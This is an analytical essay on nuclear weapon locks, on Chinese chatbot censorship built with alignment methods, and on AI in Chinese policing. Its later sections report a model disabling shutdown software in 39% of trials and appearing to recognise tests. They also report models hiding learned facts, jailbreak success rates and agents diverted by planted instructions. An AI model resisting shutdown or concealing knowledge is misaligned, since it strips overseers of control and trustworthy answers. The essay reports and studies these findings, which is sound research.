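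The refusal did not visibly weaken the Party either. It may not even have denied China the locks, if Hecker's group was right about Russian help. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s, but Hecker's later review of Russian sources found that they concentrated on weapons science and paid less attention to security and safety. His group's guess about the locks therefore remains unconfirmed.

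### Pakistan under General Musharraf

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 its army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the elected government. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made him an American ally. They also made the security of Pakistan's weapons an urgent worry for the United States, because armed Islamist groups operated in Pakistan and had some sympathisers in its nuclear establishment.

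George W. Bush's administration responded with a secret programme, which the New York Times revealed in November 2007. It cost almost $100 million over six years. The United States trained Pakistani personnel and supplied fences, sensors, equipment for detecting nuclear material, helicopters and night-vision goggles, but not PALs.

Pakistan's Foreign Office called the newspaper's story distorted. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Foreign Office spokesperson described the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas" along with basic detectors to stop smuggling, and said Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear. The government had a strong reason to play down the Americans' role, because it was accused at home of letting them near the bomb. But Pakistan reportedly did keep Americans away from its weapons sites, so they could not check how well it used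 the equipment.

The legal objection to sharing locks was stronger for Pakistan than for China. Pakistan tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban on assistance applied, although lawyers could still argue over whether a lock helps anyone make a weapon. Washington also had the same reasons to protect its designs as it had with China and, as RAND points out, little history of working with Pakistan's nuclear experts.

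Pakistan also had an objection, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. There is no public evidence that the Americans planned one, but the suspicion was rational. A good lock is hard to study by taking it apart, so the Pakistanis could not easily have checked. They would have had to trust the United States with their deterrent against India, even though Washington had cut off military aid in 1990 over the same nuclear programme.

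A description alone, like the one the Soviet Union received, would have avoided this problem. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design. If so, Pakistan's fear of a kill switch would have stopped it from using American hardware, but not from locking its weapons.

### Locks and readiness

American policymakers had another reason to withhold the locks. RAND reports they feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation. Some had similarly feared that locks would lead the Soviet Union to put its weapons on fuller alert.

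Pakistan was then believed to store its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and possibly in pieces. This crude form of negative control has advantages that a lock lacks. A thief who gets into one building does not leave with a usable weapon. A frightened government needs time to assemble its weapons, and may learn in the meantime that a warning was false. If Pakistan had assembled its weapons because it trusted the locks, it would have given up those protections.

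In testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an analyst warned that Pakistan was shifting towards greater readiness and might deploy short-range weapons. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Congress by Kerr and Nikitin (2016), estimated that Pakistan had about 110 to 130 warheads and described its new doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence", which included new types of weapon. So withholding American locks did not keep readiness down for good. This does not settle the argument, because Pakistan made the change mainly out of fear of a rapid Indian attack with conventional forces, which had nothing to do with locks.

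That weakens the case for withholding the locks. If India's army was going to push Pakistan towards readiness anyway, it would have been better for the weapons to have good locks by then. A supporter of the refusal could reply that American locks would have brought that readiness sooner. Nobody can test this, but the reply depends on Pakistan being unable to build adequate locks itself, which its officials deny.

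### What the help did for Pakistan's generals

Musharraf's government stood to gain more than safety from a secure arsenal. Control of the bomb was one source of the army's power over civilian politicians. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister from 1988 to 1990, complained that the army had kept parts of the nuclear programme from her. Musharraf's government controlled the arsenal through the Strategic Plans Division, a military body that serves as the secretariat of the country's nuclear command. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former officer of the division, writes that it "tightly controls the narrative and direction of all nuclear issues".

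American training and equipment made this body better at its job. They also supported its claim that only the army could keep the weapons from extremists, which was one of Musharraf's best arguments for foreign backing.

In November 2007, American officials treated emergency rule in Pakistan as a political problem and the security of its nuclear weapons as a technical one, although General Musharraf was in charge of both. Musharraf had declared a state of emergency and suspended the constitution. Agence France-Presse reported that the deputy secretary of state, John Negroponte, warned him in Islamabad that the United States would review its $10 billion in military aid unless he lifted the emergency before elections. The same week, Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was "confident" that the weapons were secure.

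Musharraf resigned in August 2008 after his opponents won the elections. A month later, in a speech that Kerr and Nikitin quote in an earlier edition of *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, Mullen said that the controls on the weapons had not changed with the government. This was reassuring to foreigners worried about theft, as he intended, but for Pakistani voters it also meant that the election had not moved control of the bomb from the generals to the new elected government.

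Still, the programme contributed only modestly to this. The army had dominated Pakistani politics for decades before it received any American sensors, and the military aid under review was about 100 times as large as the nuclear security package. The items in the package also differed in how useful they were for repression. A fence around a bunker is of little use against demonstrators, but the army can use helicopters and night-vision goggles anywhere. Screening nuclear staff lies somewhere in between, because it can catch a scientist who sympathises with terrorists but also gives the security services an official reason to investigate what scientists think.

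### Why Russia got more

The United States did share complex techniques with Russia. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran from 1994 to 2007, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on protecting warheads from accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Their scientists had been visiting each other since 1992, and Hecker recalls that they dealt with each other as peers. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so the Americans expected to learn more from the Russians than from the Chinese and to give away less.

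Russia had an elected president in 1994, which may have made the agreement easier to defend in Washington. But the exchange continued for seven years after Vladimir Putin came to power, while he brought television and the regional governments under his control. The Americans did not make their help conditional on how Russia was governed.

American officials refused China and Pakistan for reasons other than a fear that locks would strengthen their rulers. They rejected China's first request because of a doubtful reading of a treaty. They rejected the later ones because locks had become difficult to explain without revealing how warheads work, and because Tiananmen and then the spy scandal had made any favour to China's weapons scientists politically damaging. With Pakistan, they worried about the treaty and about readiness, but an offer of American locks might still have failed because Pakistan's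 generals did not want an American device inside their bombs.

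## Chatbot training methods turned to censorship in China

Researchers published their methods for keeping chatbots from giving dangerous or abusive answers. Unlike the designers of modern nuclear locks, they could explain their work without giving away weapons secrets. Chinese companies now use those safety methods to keep chatbots from discussing the Tiananmen killings and many other subjects with the country's citizens.

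A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers can control what it talks about by choosing that text, by training the model further, and by checking its conversations as they happen. Chinese companies do all three, because the law largely requires it.

### The Chinese rules

The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in the summer of 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the older censorship system, in which companies censor content and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) punishes those that do it badly. Like AI laws elsewhere, the Measures protect privacy and public safety. But Article 4 also requires AI services to uphold "core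 socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. CAC teams have also audited models, focusing strongly on how they answer politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content", which suggests that the regulator makes little distinction between the two.

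The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, turns the law into engineering steps. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, developers collect a great deal of text and remove duplicates, personal information, pornography and junk. The crudest filters count forbidden words. Better ones use a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories and can recognise a theme even when no forbidden word appears.

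A censor can use the same methods that train chatbots to avoid harmful content, changing only the list of what to avoid. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 Financial Times article on how Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and build sets of sensitive keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training.

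The national standard also requires a company to sample each source before and after collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must then filter whatever is left. An entire website can count as one source, so if a foreign news site often criticises the Party, the company could have to exclude its football reports as well as its political coverage.

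A model cannot repeat a fact that was filtered out of its training data unless somebody supplies it later. But filtering is expensive, because a developer who changes the data has to train the model again from the start. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, also consider it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable from so much text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) supports this view, finding that Alibaba's Qwen3 models had learned the correct facts about sensitive topics and had been trained to hide them.

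Censored text affects foreign models too. Ahmed and colleagues (2025), whose results Lantern summarises, asked seven American models the same questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Every model showed bias on at least one measure. Answers in simplified characters were more neutral, less opinionated and more similar to censored writing. The American companies probably didn't intend this. They trained their models on text from the Chinese internet, which had already been censored.

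### Alignment training

A model fresh from its first training will continue any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Alignment training is supposed to turn it into a helpful assistant that declines such requests. In RLHF, which relies on human ratings, the developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

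P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the chatbot might otherwise learn to produce strange text that scores well but isn't useful.

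Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about June 1989. Answer A describes the army killing protesters, and answer B is an apology that the assistant cannot discuss the subject. If the raters pick A, the reward model learns to score A higher. If their employer has told them to pick B, A and B swap places in the formula and nothing else changes. The formula does not include who the raters are, what they believe or who pays them.

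Newer methods need fewer human raters. In Constitutional AI, which the American company Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles, and is then trained on the results. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Ball and Hackemann note that these methods give a censor more flexibility, because editing a document is easier than collecting thousands of new judgements. In May 2024 the CAC revealed plans for a chatbot whose guidelines would include the 14-point political philosophy of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

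According to a 2024 account by Lin that Ball and Hackemann cite, the CAC also tells companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. A company can use these prompts directly in alignment training by marking the refusal as the better answer each time.

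Under the national standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The requirement to answer other questions shows that the regulators also want chatbots to be useful, since without it a company could comply with a model that refused everything.

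### Controls while the chatbot is running

Alignment training makes a model less likely to give unwanted answers but can't guarantee that it won't, so companies everywhere add controls around the finished model. They write a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions placed before each conversation. They also run classifiers that check the user's question, the model's answer or both, and block anything disallowed. Western companies use these classifiers to catch requests for weapons or malware. Both controls are quick and inexpensive to change, but they don't alter the model itself.

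Ablove and colleagues studied how such controls work in five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran all 240 versions five times on every service in March 2025. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's server to see what the server sent before the page displayed it.

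The services blocked some questions on arrival, some web searches and some answers. In several cases the model generated a nearly complete answer that reached the user's computer, but a filter outside the model blocked it and the browser never showed it.

Four of the services blocked the same questions in all five runs. The blocking of answers was less consistent. According to Lantern's summary of the study, there were 349 queries whose answers a service blocked at least once, but only 29 whose answers were blocked every time. Ablove and colleagues conclude that alignment is too unreliable for companies under strict legal orders, so these companies rely instead on the kind of blocking they used for search engines and chat apps.

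### How much the models censor

Pan and Xu's study is the most careful comparison between Chinese and American models. They collected 145 questions about Chinese politics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, the models from China refused at these rates:

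| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |

The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

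Chinese training data could explain some of this, even without deliberate censorship by the companies. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The models refused less often, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models came much closer to the American ones, so general weakness is not a good explanation. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. It also includes only one Chinese model from 2025.

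Other work on DeepSeek is consistent with this. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked the company's R1 model to comment on 646 sensitive topics, and the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model used in making R1, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored about 13% of them. That could mean DeepSeek added most of the censorship late in training, although almost any other model would also censor fewer of these prompts than R1, because the researchers chose them for being censored by R1.

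### Have alignment researchers built a censor's toolkit?

Ball and Hackemann, who work in AI alignment, argue that their field has unintentionally built tools for censorship. Researchers define alignment as making AI follow human intentions and values, but nothing in the methods ensures that those humans are good. Better alignment therefore gives a censor better tools. Ball and Hackemann think alignment serves both censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it. They see the danger growing because people increasingly get information from chatbots, a few companies make most of the models, and many governments are becoming more authoritarian.

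They extend the charge beyond autocracies, describing pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, which went on to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The changes apparently came through the system prompt. Some of them also led Grok to praise Hitler, which shows that people who steer a model don't always get the results they want.

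Any alignment suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count steering as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it. The Chinese rules clearly count as misuse on human rights grounds. Grok is a harder case under American law. The US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it may protect an owner who chooses to slant one. Americans who dislike Grok can use another chatbot, though, while the Chinese government blocks the main foreign chatbots and holds the domestic ones to the same rules.

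That difference also limits the remedies. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose how they align their models, independent auditors to check, competition to preserve a variety of models, and schools to teach people to recognise manipulation. In China the state would control the disclosure, the auditors and the schools. Competition would not help much either, because every provider needed the government's permission. Ablove and colleagues count 188 approved providers with more than 600 million users in 2024. The most promising proposal for China is a set of standard tests for censorship, because outsiders can run them on a model without its maker's cooperation.

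Ball and Hackemann also consider whether alignment research should stop. A libertarian might say that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training) help safeguard freedom. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because unaligned models can help criminals and harm vulnerable users, and because the dangers grow as AI acts more independently. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the problem, since a government that wants to censor AI can ban the models it dislikes. This objection matters most here, and they offer little reply to it.

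### What the published methods added

China had been censoring the internet for more than two decades before it had chatbots. Its Great Firewall dates from the late 1990s, and companies such as Tencent, which owns WeChat, had long filtered messages and images. In February 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, the government began blocking it. Without alignment training, the government could have kept blocking foreign chatbots and made domestic ones run behind keyword filters, as they partly do today.

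American researchers published these methods for everyone rather than giving them to China as aid. Chinese laboratories had people who could read the papers and could very likely have developed similar methods on their own. Keeping the methods from China would have required the whole field to stop publishing, which would also have slowed safety work everywhere else.

The timing also suggests that the law led to the heavy censorship. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, and it was the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 Measures. RLHF was already public knowledge by then, so the technique alone had not produced heavy censorship. Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM may also have been more open because it came out of a university.

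Still, alignment can censor in ways that a filter cannot. Users can see when a filter has blocked an answer, but a trained model can give a smooth answer that hides the omission. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and explained that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A reader who knows the subject will notice, but someone who asked in order to learn may not. The effects of training also remain when other people download the model, so a copy of DeepSeek's model running in Brazil keeps the habits it learned, even though the filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't affect it.

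Alignment probably also made the Chinese government more willing to allow chatbots, a less obvious effect that may be larger. A government this worried about political speech might never have let hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot whose answers nobody could control through training. Chinese users got a useful tool that, on political subjects, persuasively repeats the Party's version. It is hard to say whether this leaves them worse informed than a search engine with missing results would, and the refusal rates don't settle the question.

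### Strict about politics, lax about misuse

A model can be heavily censored on political topics and still be easy to misuse, as DeepSeek's R1-0528, from 2025, shows. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported that the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

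In December, CAISI called the same model, R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Asked in Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with roughly a quarter of the Party talking points in the test. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also agreed with roughly a quarter in Chinese, but with only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot had apparently produced a model that is heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in the other languages tested.

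CAISI is not a neutral judge. The Commerce Secretary announced its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also tested downloaded copies of the models, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so its results leave out the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own servers. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for bias to explain, and anyone can download the same copies to check the results.

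Chinese companies could use the same methods to train chatbots to censor political answers and to resist jailbreaks. The most likely reason for the gap is that they trained hardest on what their regulator, the CAC, checked. The CAC audits political answers and can shut down a service over them. In 2025 it apparently put much less pressure on companies to make their chatbots resist jailbreaks.

Newer tests show some improvement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where the purpose was stated less plainly. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The *UK AISI /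 CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI produced with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that a newer Moonshot model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

None of this measures whether a model stays under its operator's control, and loss of that control is the danger that most worries foreign governments. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested this in October 2026 with 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions on several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Years of rules about political speech had evidently not made DeepSeek's models reliably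 allow shutdown without that instruction. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour may differ.

Censorship therefore does not bring the other kinds of control with it. It is harder to tell whether misuse safeguards would strengthen censorship. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed almost all of a Qwen model's political refusals while it kept refusing harmful requests, so the two kinds of refusal can be separated within a single model. Outsiders may still struggle to tell which kind they are seeing. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers lack systematic ways to distinguish them, and tests one method, which removes the political content from a prompt and checks whether the model becomes more willing to answer.

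The comparison between R1-0528's two scores is also flawed because CAISI used a jailbreak for the malicious requests and ordinary questions for the political ones. A jailbreak might have overcome the model's political training just as easily. It worked at least partly on Qwen3, where the researchers who found the model withholding facts recovered many of them using techniques that included a known form of jailbreak.

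Teaching a Chinese company to train its model to refuse requests for help creating a pathogen adds little to censorship, because the company already knows how to train refusals. Sharing a general method for making refusals resist jailbreaks could do real damage, because it could protect political refusals too. GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than earlier Chinese models, but CAISI did not test whether its political refusals had also become harder to break. If they have, a student in Shanghai who used to get an account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown by rewording the question may now get a refusal every time.

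## AI in Chinese surveillance and policing

Chinese police were using AI to recognise faces years before the government had chatbots to censor. Whether help with controlling AI would make the police more effective depends on what limits them now. If they can already control their systems and are limited mainly by bad data or too few officers, a technique for controlling AI would add little.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *The party's AI*, a broad survey of these systems, in December 2025. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) drew on procurement documents, police announcements and state media. They warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, so some of what the survey describes may still be marketing.

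### From the street to the prison

Outside estimates generally put the number of surveillance cameras in China in the hundreds of millions. But recognising a face achieves little unless someone connects the sighting to other records and sends officers in time. Ryan and colleagues think the Chinese government now wants to use AI to solve this problem.

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has run an operations centre called the City Brain since 2018. It tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and by 2021 it reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras. Zhangjiang, a town in the district, hired the technology company Baidu to build a platform that spots illegal parking and raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. The specification did not define which crowds should set off the alarm.

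In 2020 a police newspaper reported that a similar system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its City Brain in February 2025, and many local police bureaus announced similar additions that year. Police in Weiyuan County, in the north-west, said theirs could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers.

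Shanghai's courts and prosecutors share the 206 System, which iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It reviews evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, to inform decisions about arrest and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy. Defendants also had little chance of acquittal, since courts across China acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

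Shanghai has also given its prosecutors language models that check their decisions. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and send a form to a senior official. A human still decides, but choosing probation in these cases now takes more work than accepting the model's recommendation.

Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a face-recognition roll call that flagged inmates who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. If an angry face is a poor guide to what a prisoner will do, making the software follow instructions more reliably won't improve its predictions. The prison administration in Fujian province says it uses DeepSeek to make predictions from inmates' communications, family background and risk assessments.

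Monitoring minority languages is difficult because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly. China has too few speakers of these languages to make better models profitable, so the state is paying for them itself. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, to build models in all four languages and use them to analyse public opinion. Its researchers want to produce a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that covers text, pictures and video, and they intend to apply it to speakers in neighbouring countries too. A reliable way to shut a model down would not give them the additional text or the more capable models they need.

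### What face recognition did to unrest

The best measurement of whether police AI prevents protest is a few years old. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest in China since the early 2010s with records of police purchases of facial-recognition AI. They could not simply compare places with more AI to places with less, because police bought more of it after unrest.

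Instead, the economists used the weather. Unrest is likelier in some weather than in other weather, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China, and police purchases do not affect the weather. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI. Their basic estimate was:

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

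Here A is how far the police's accumulated AI purchases are above the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Where the police have an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they have one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

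The reduction was at least half where the police had both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other government agencies also made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result is not simply due to competent local governments that like technology. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

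Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, and places that bought more AI may also have changed their policing in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations and found no support for them. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Still, their results suggest that face recognition helped the police suppress unrest without any special technique for keeping AI under control.

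### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but doubt that it can pick out future opponents from millions of people whom nobody suspects. A predictive system gives each person a score, and the ruler has to choose the score at which the police act. With a low threshold, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, and with a high one, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

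Their main evidence is China's Covid-19 health codes. A phone app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

That November, people in many cities protested against the lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government abruptly lifted many of the restrictions, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls until they cause a backlash and then suddenly loosens them.

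The episode only partly supports their argument. Some red codes were mistakes, but officials in Henan assigned theirs deliberately, and the software worked as they intended. Stronger access control might even have protected the depositors by keeping local officials from changing the codes. The codes were also meant to track infection rather than disloyalty, and people would probably have hated years of lockdowns even if every code had been correct.

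Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but it later helped the police find the people who took part. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with the police.

### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian also make a mathematical argument. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats, and a system is 99% accurate on both threats and innocent people. It will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag 1% of the 999,990 innocent people, or about 10,000. Only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. They conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

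The formula behind the example is:

share of flags that are right = sT / (sT + f(N − T))

N is the number of people, T the number of real threats, s the share of threats that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. With s fixed at 99%, the result depends heavily on f:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Threats caught | Share of flags that are right |
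|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |

So better AI could help a ruler a great deal if it lowered f. With any given system, a ruler can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold and missing more threats, but a better system can reduce both kinds of error. The ruler would still have to choose a threshold, but the choice would matter much less if it only changed the number of false alarms from one to two.

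Very low error rates are plausible for identifying people. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *智慧刑侦实战应用系统(2026年升级改造)*, a set of requirements for upgrading its criminal-investigation software, specifies a false-match rate of at most 0.00001%, or one error in ten million comparisons, for what is evidently iris recognition. Even at that rate, comparing one image with 25 million others, roughly the population of Shanghai, would produce two or three false matches on average. The police set this rate as a target for a supplier, and the finished system may not meet it.

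Prediction is harder than iris recognition because an iris stays much the same, while a person's decision to join a protest next month may depend on events that haven't happened yet and so aren't in today's data. Anastasopoulos and Lian are probably right that population-wide prediction will stay unreliable, though the reason is missing information rather than arithmetic.

The police can also reduce false alarms by scoring people twice. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau wants a system that does this every two weeks, apparently to find people who may commit extreme acts of violence. A first model scores everyone on a base list and shortlists at most some tens of thousands. The bureau then adds data from other departments, and a second model rescores the shortlist. Officers recheck the results before sending names to local police stations.

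In the example of a million people, a second test that also wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. In practice some mistakes would overlap, because both models may flag the same unusual but harmless person. Adding new data before the second test should reduce the overlap.

False alarms also do a ruler little harm if the victims cannot fight back. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, wrongly classified some people as high risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police had orders to follow the platform without question. A government willing to detain innocent members of a minority can set a low threshold for flagging people and accept the errors.

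### Evasion and bad data

Anastasopoulos and Lian's other objections are stronger. People who know that the police are watching change their behaviour. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and others speak in code or leave their phones at home. A model trained on last year's behaviour then looks for the wrong signs, and even an excellent model can't track people through phones they have left behind. Language models should detect new slang sooner than a list of forbidden words would, but companies in China still advertise for human censors with the political judgement that software lacks.

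Fear also distorts the data, and this is hard to fix. People who expect the state to read their messages pretend to be content, so even a model that interprets the messages perfectly will produce wrong estimates of what they think.

Officials also distort the records. Those whose careers depend on stability have reason to hide incidents, but they may exaggerate threats if Beijing demands vigilance. A model trained on their reports will reproduce these distortions in output that looks precise. The central government could check the reports against camera footage or phone records, but a local officer who has to report back on a flagged person can still write what superiors want to read.

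None of these problems comes from an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. A face-recognition classifier compares two images and produces a score. It does not pursue a task by its own methods or resist being switched off, so techniques for preventing loss of control improve it very little. Some other safety techniques could improve it more. Making image classifiers reliable on unusual inputs, for example, could help a police camera recognise someone wearing make-up designed to confuse it.

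### Police agents in 2026

AI agents may change this, because they choose their own steps and can use other software. In May 2026, three Chinese regulators issued guidelines to promote and standardise agents. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) lists the judiciary and e-government among the 19 priority uses. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that "safety and controllability" is a guiding principle and that the regulators support mandatory standards for agents in public security. The CAC, the internet regulator that also oversees chatbot censorship, warned that agents' high autonomy and permissions bring security risks (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The Chinese government evidently has its own reasons to want agents under control.

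Shanghai's police are already buying AI agents. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau Minhang Branch's *闵行公安分局警务智能体协同支撑系统建设项目* (2026) is one district's tender, with a budget of 1.38 million yuan and bids due in August. It cites an instruction from the city's police headquarters that every district branch build agents. One of Minhang's agents will look for touts, people who illegally resell things such as tickets. It will combine movements tracked by an existing video system with records of known touts, grade the resulting alerts and send them to officers, who decide what to do. Another will profile new police recruits, including their weaknesses and the jobs that might suit them.

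The Shanghai Public Security Bureau wants a "robot" that can work more independently on fraud cases. The robot would query police data in repeated rounds, request further evidence, map the connections and write a first report on every case. Human investigators would take over the cases it could not resolve. In a separate tender, *经侦信息综合应用（2026年升级改造）*, the city's economic-crime police budgeted 5.038 million yuan for a system of cooperating agents whose goals include "intelligent decision-making".

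These documents record what the police want to buy, which may differ from what they get. The systems they describe would also leave arrests to officers. But AI agents could still reduce the time people spend checking what the machines flag, which now limits surveillance.

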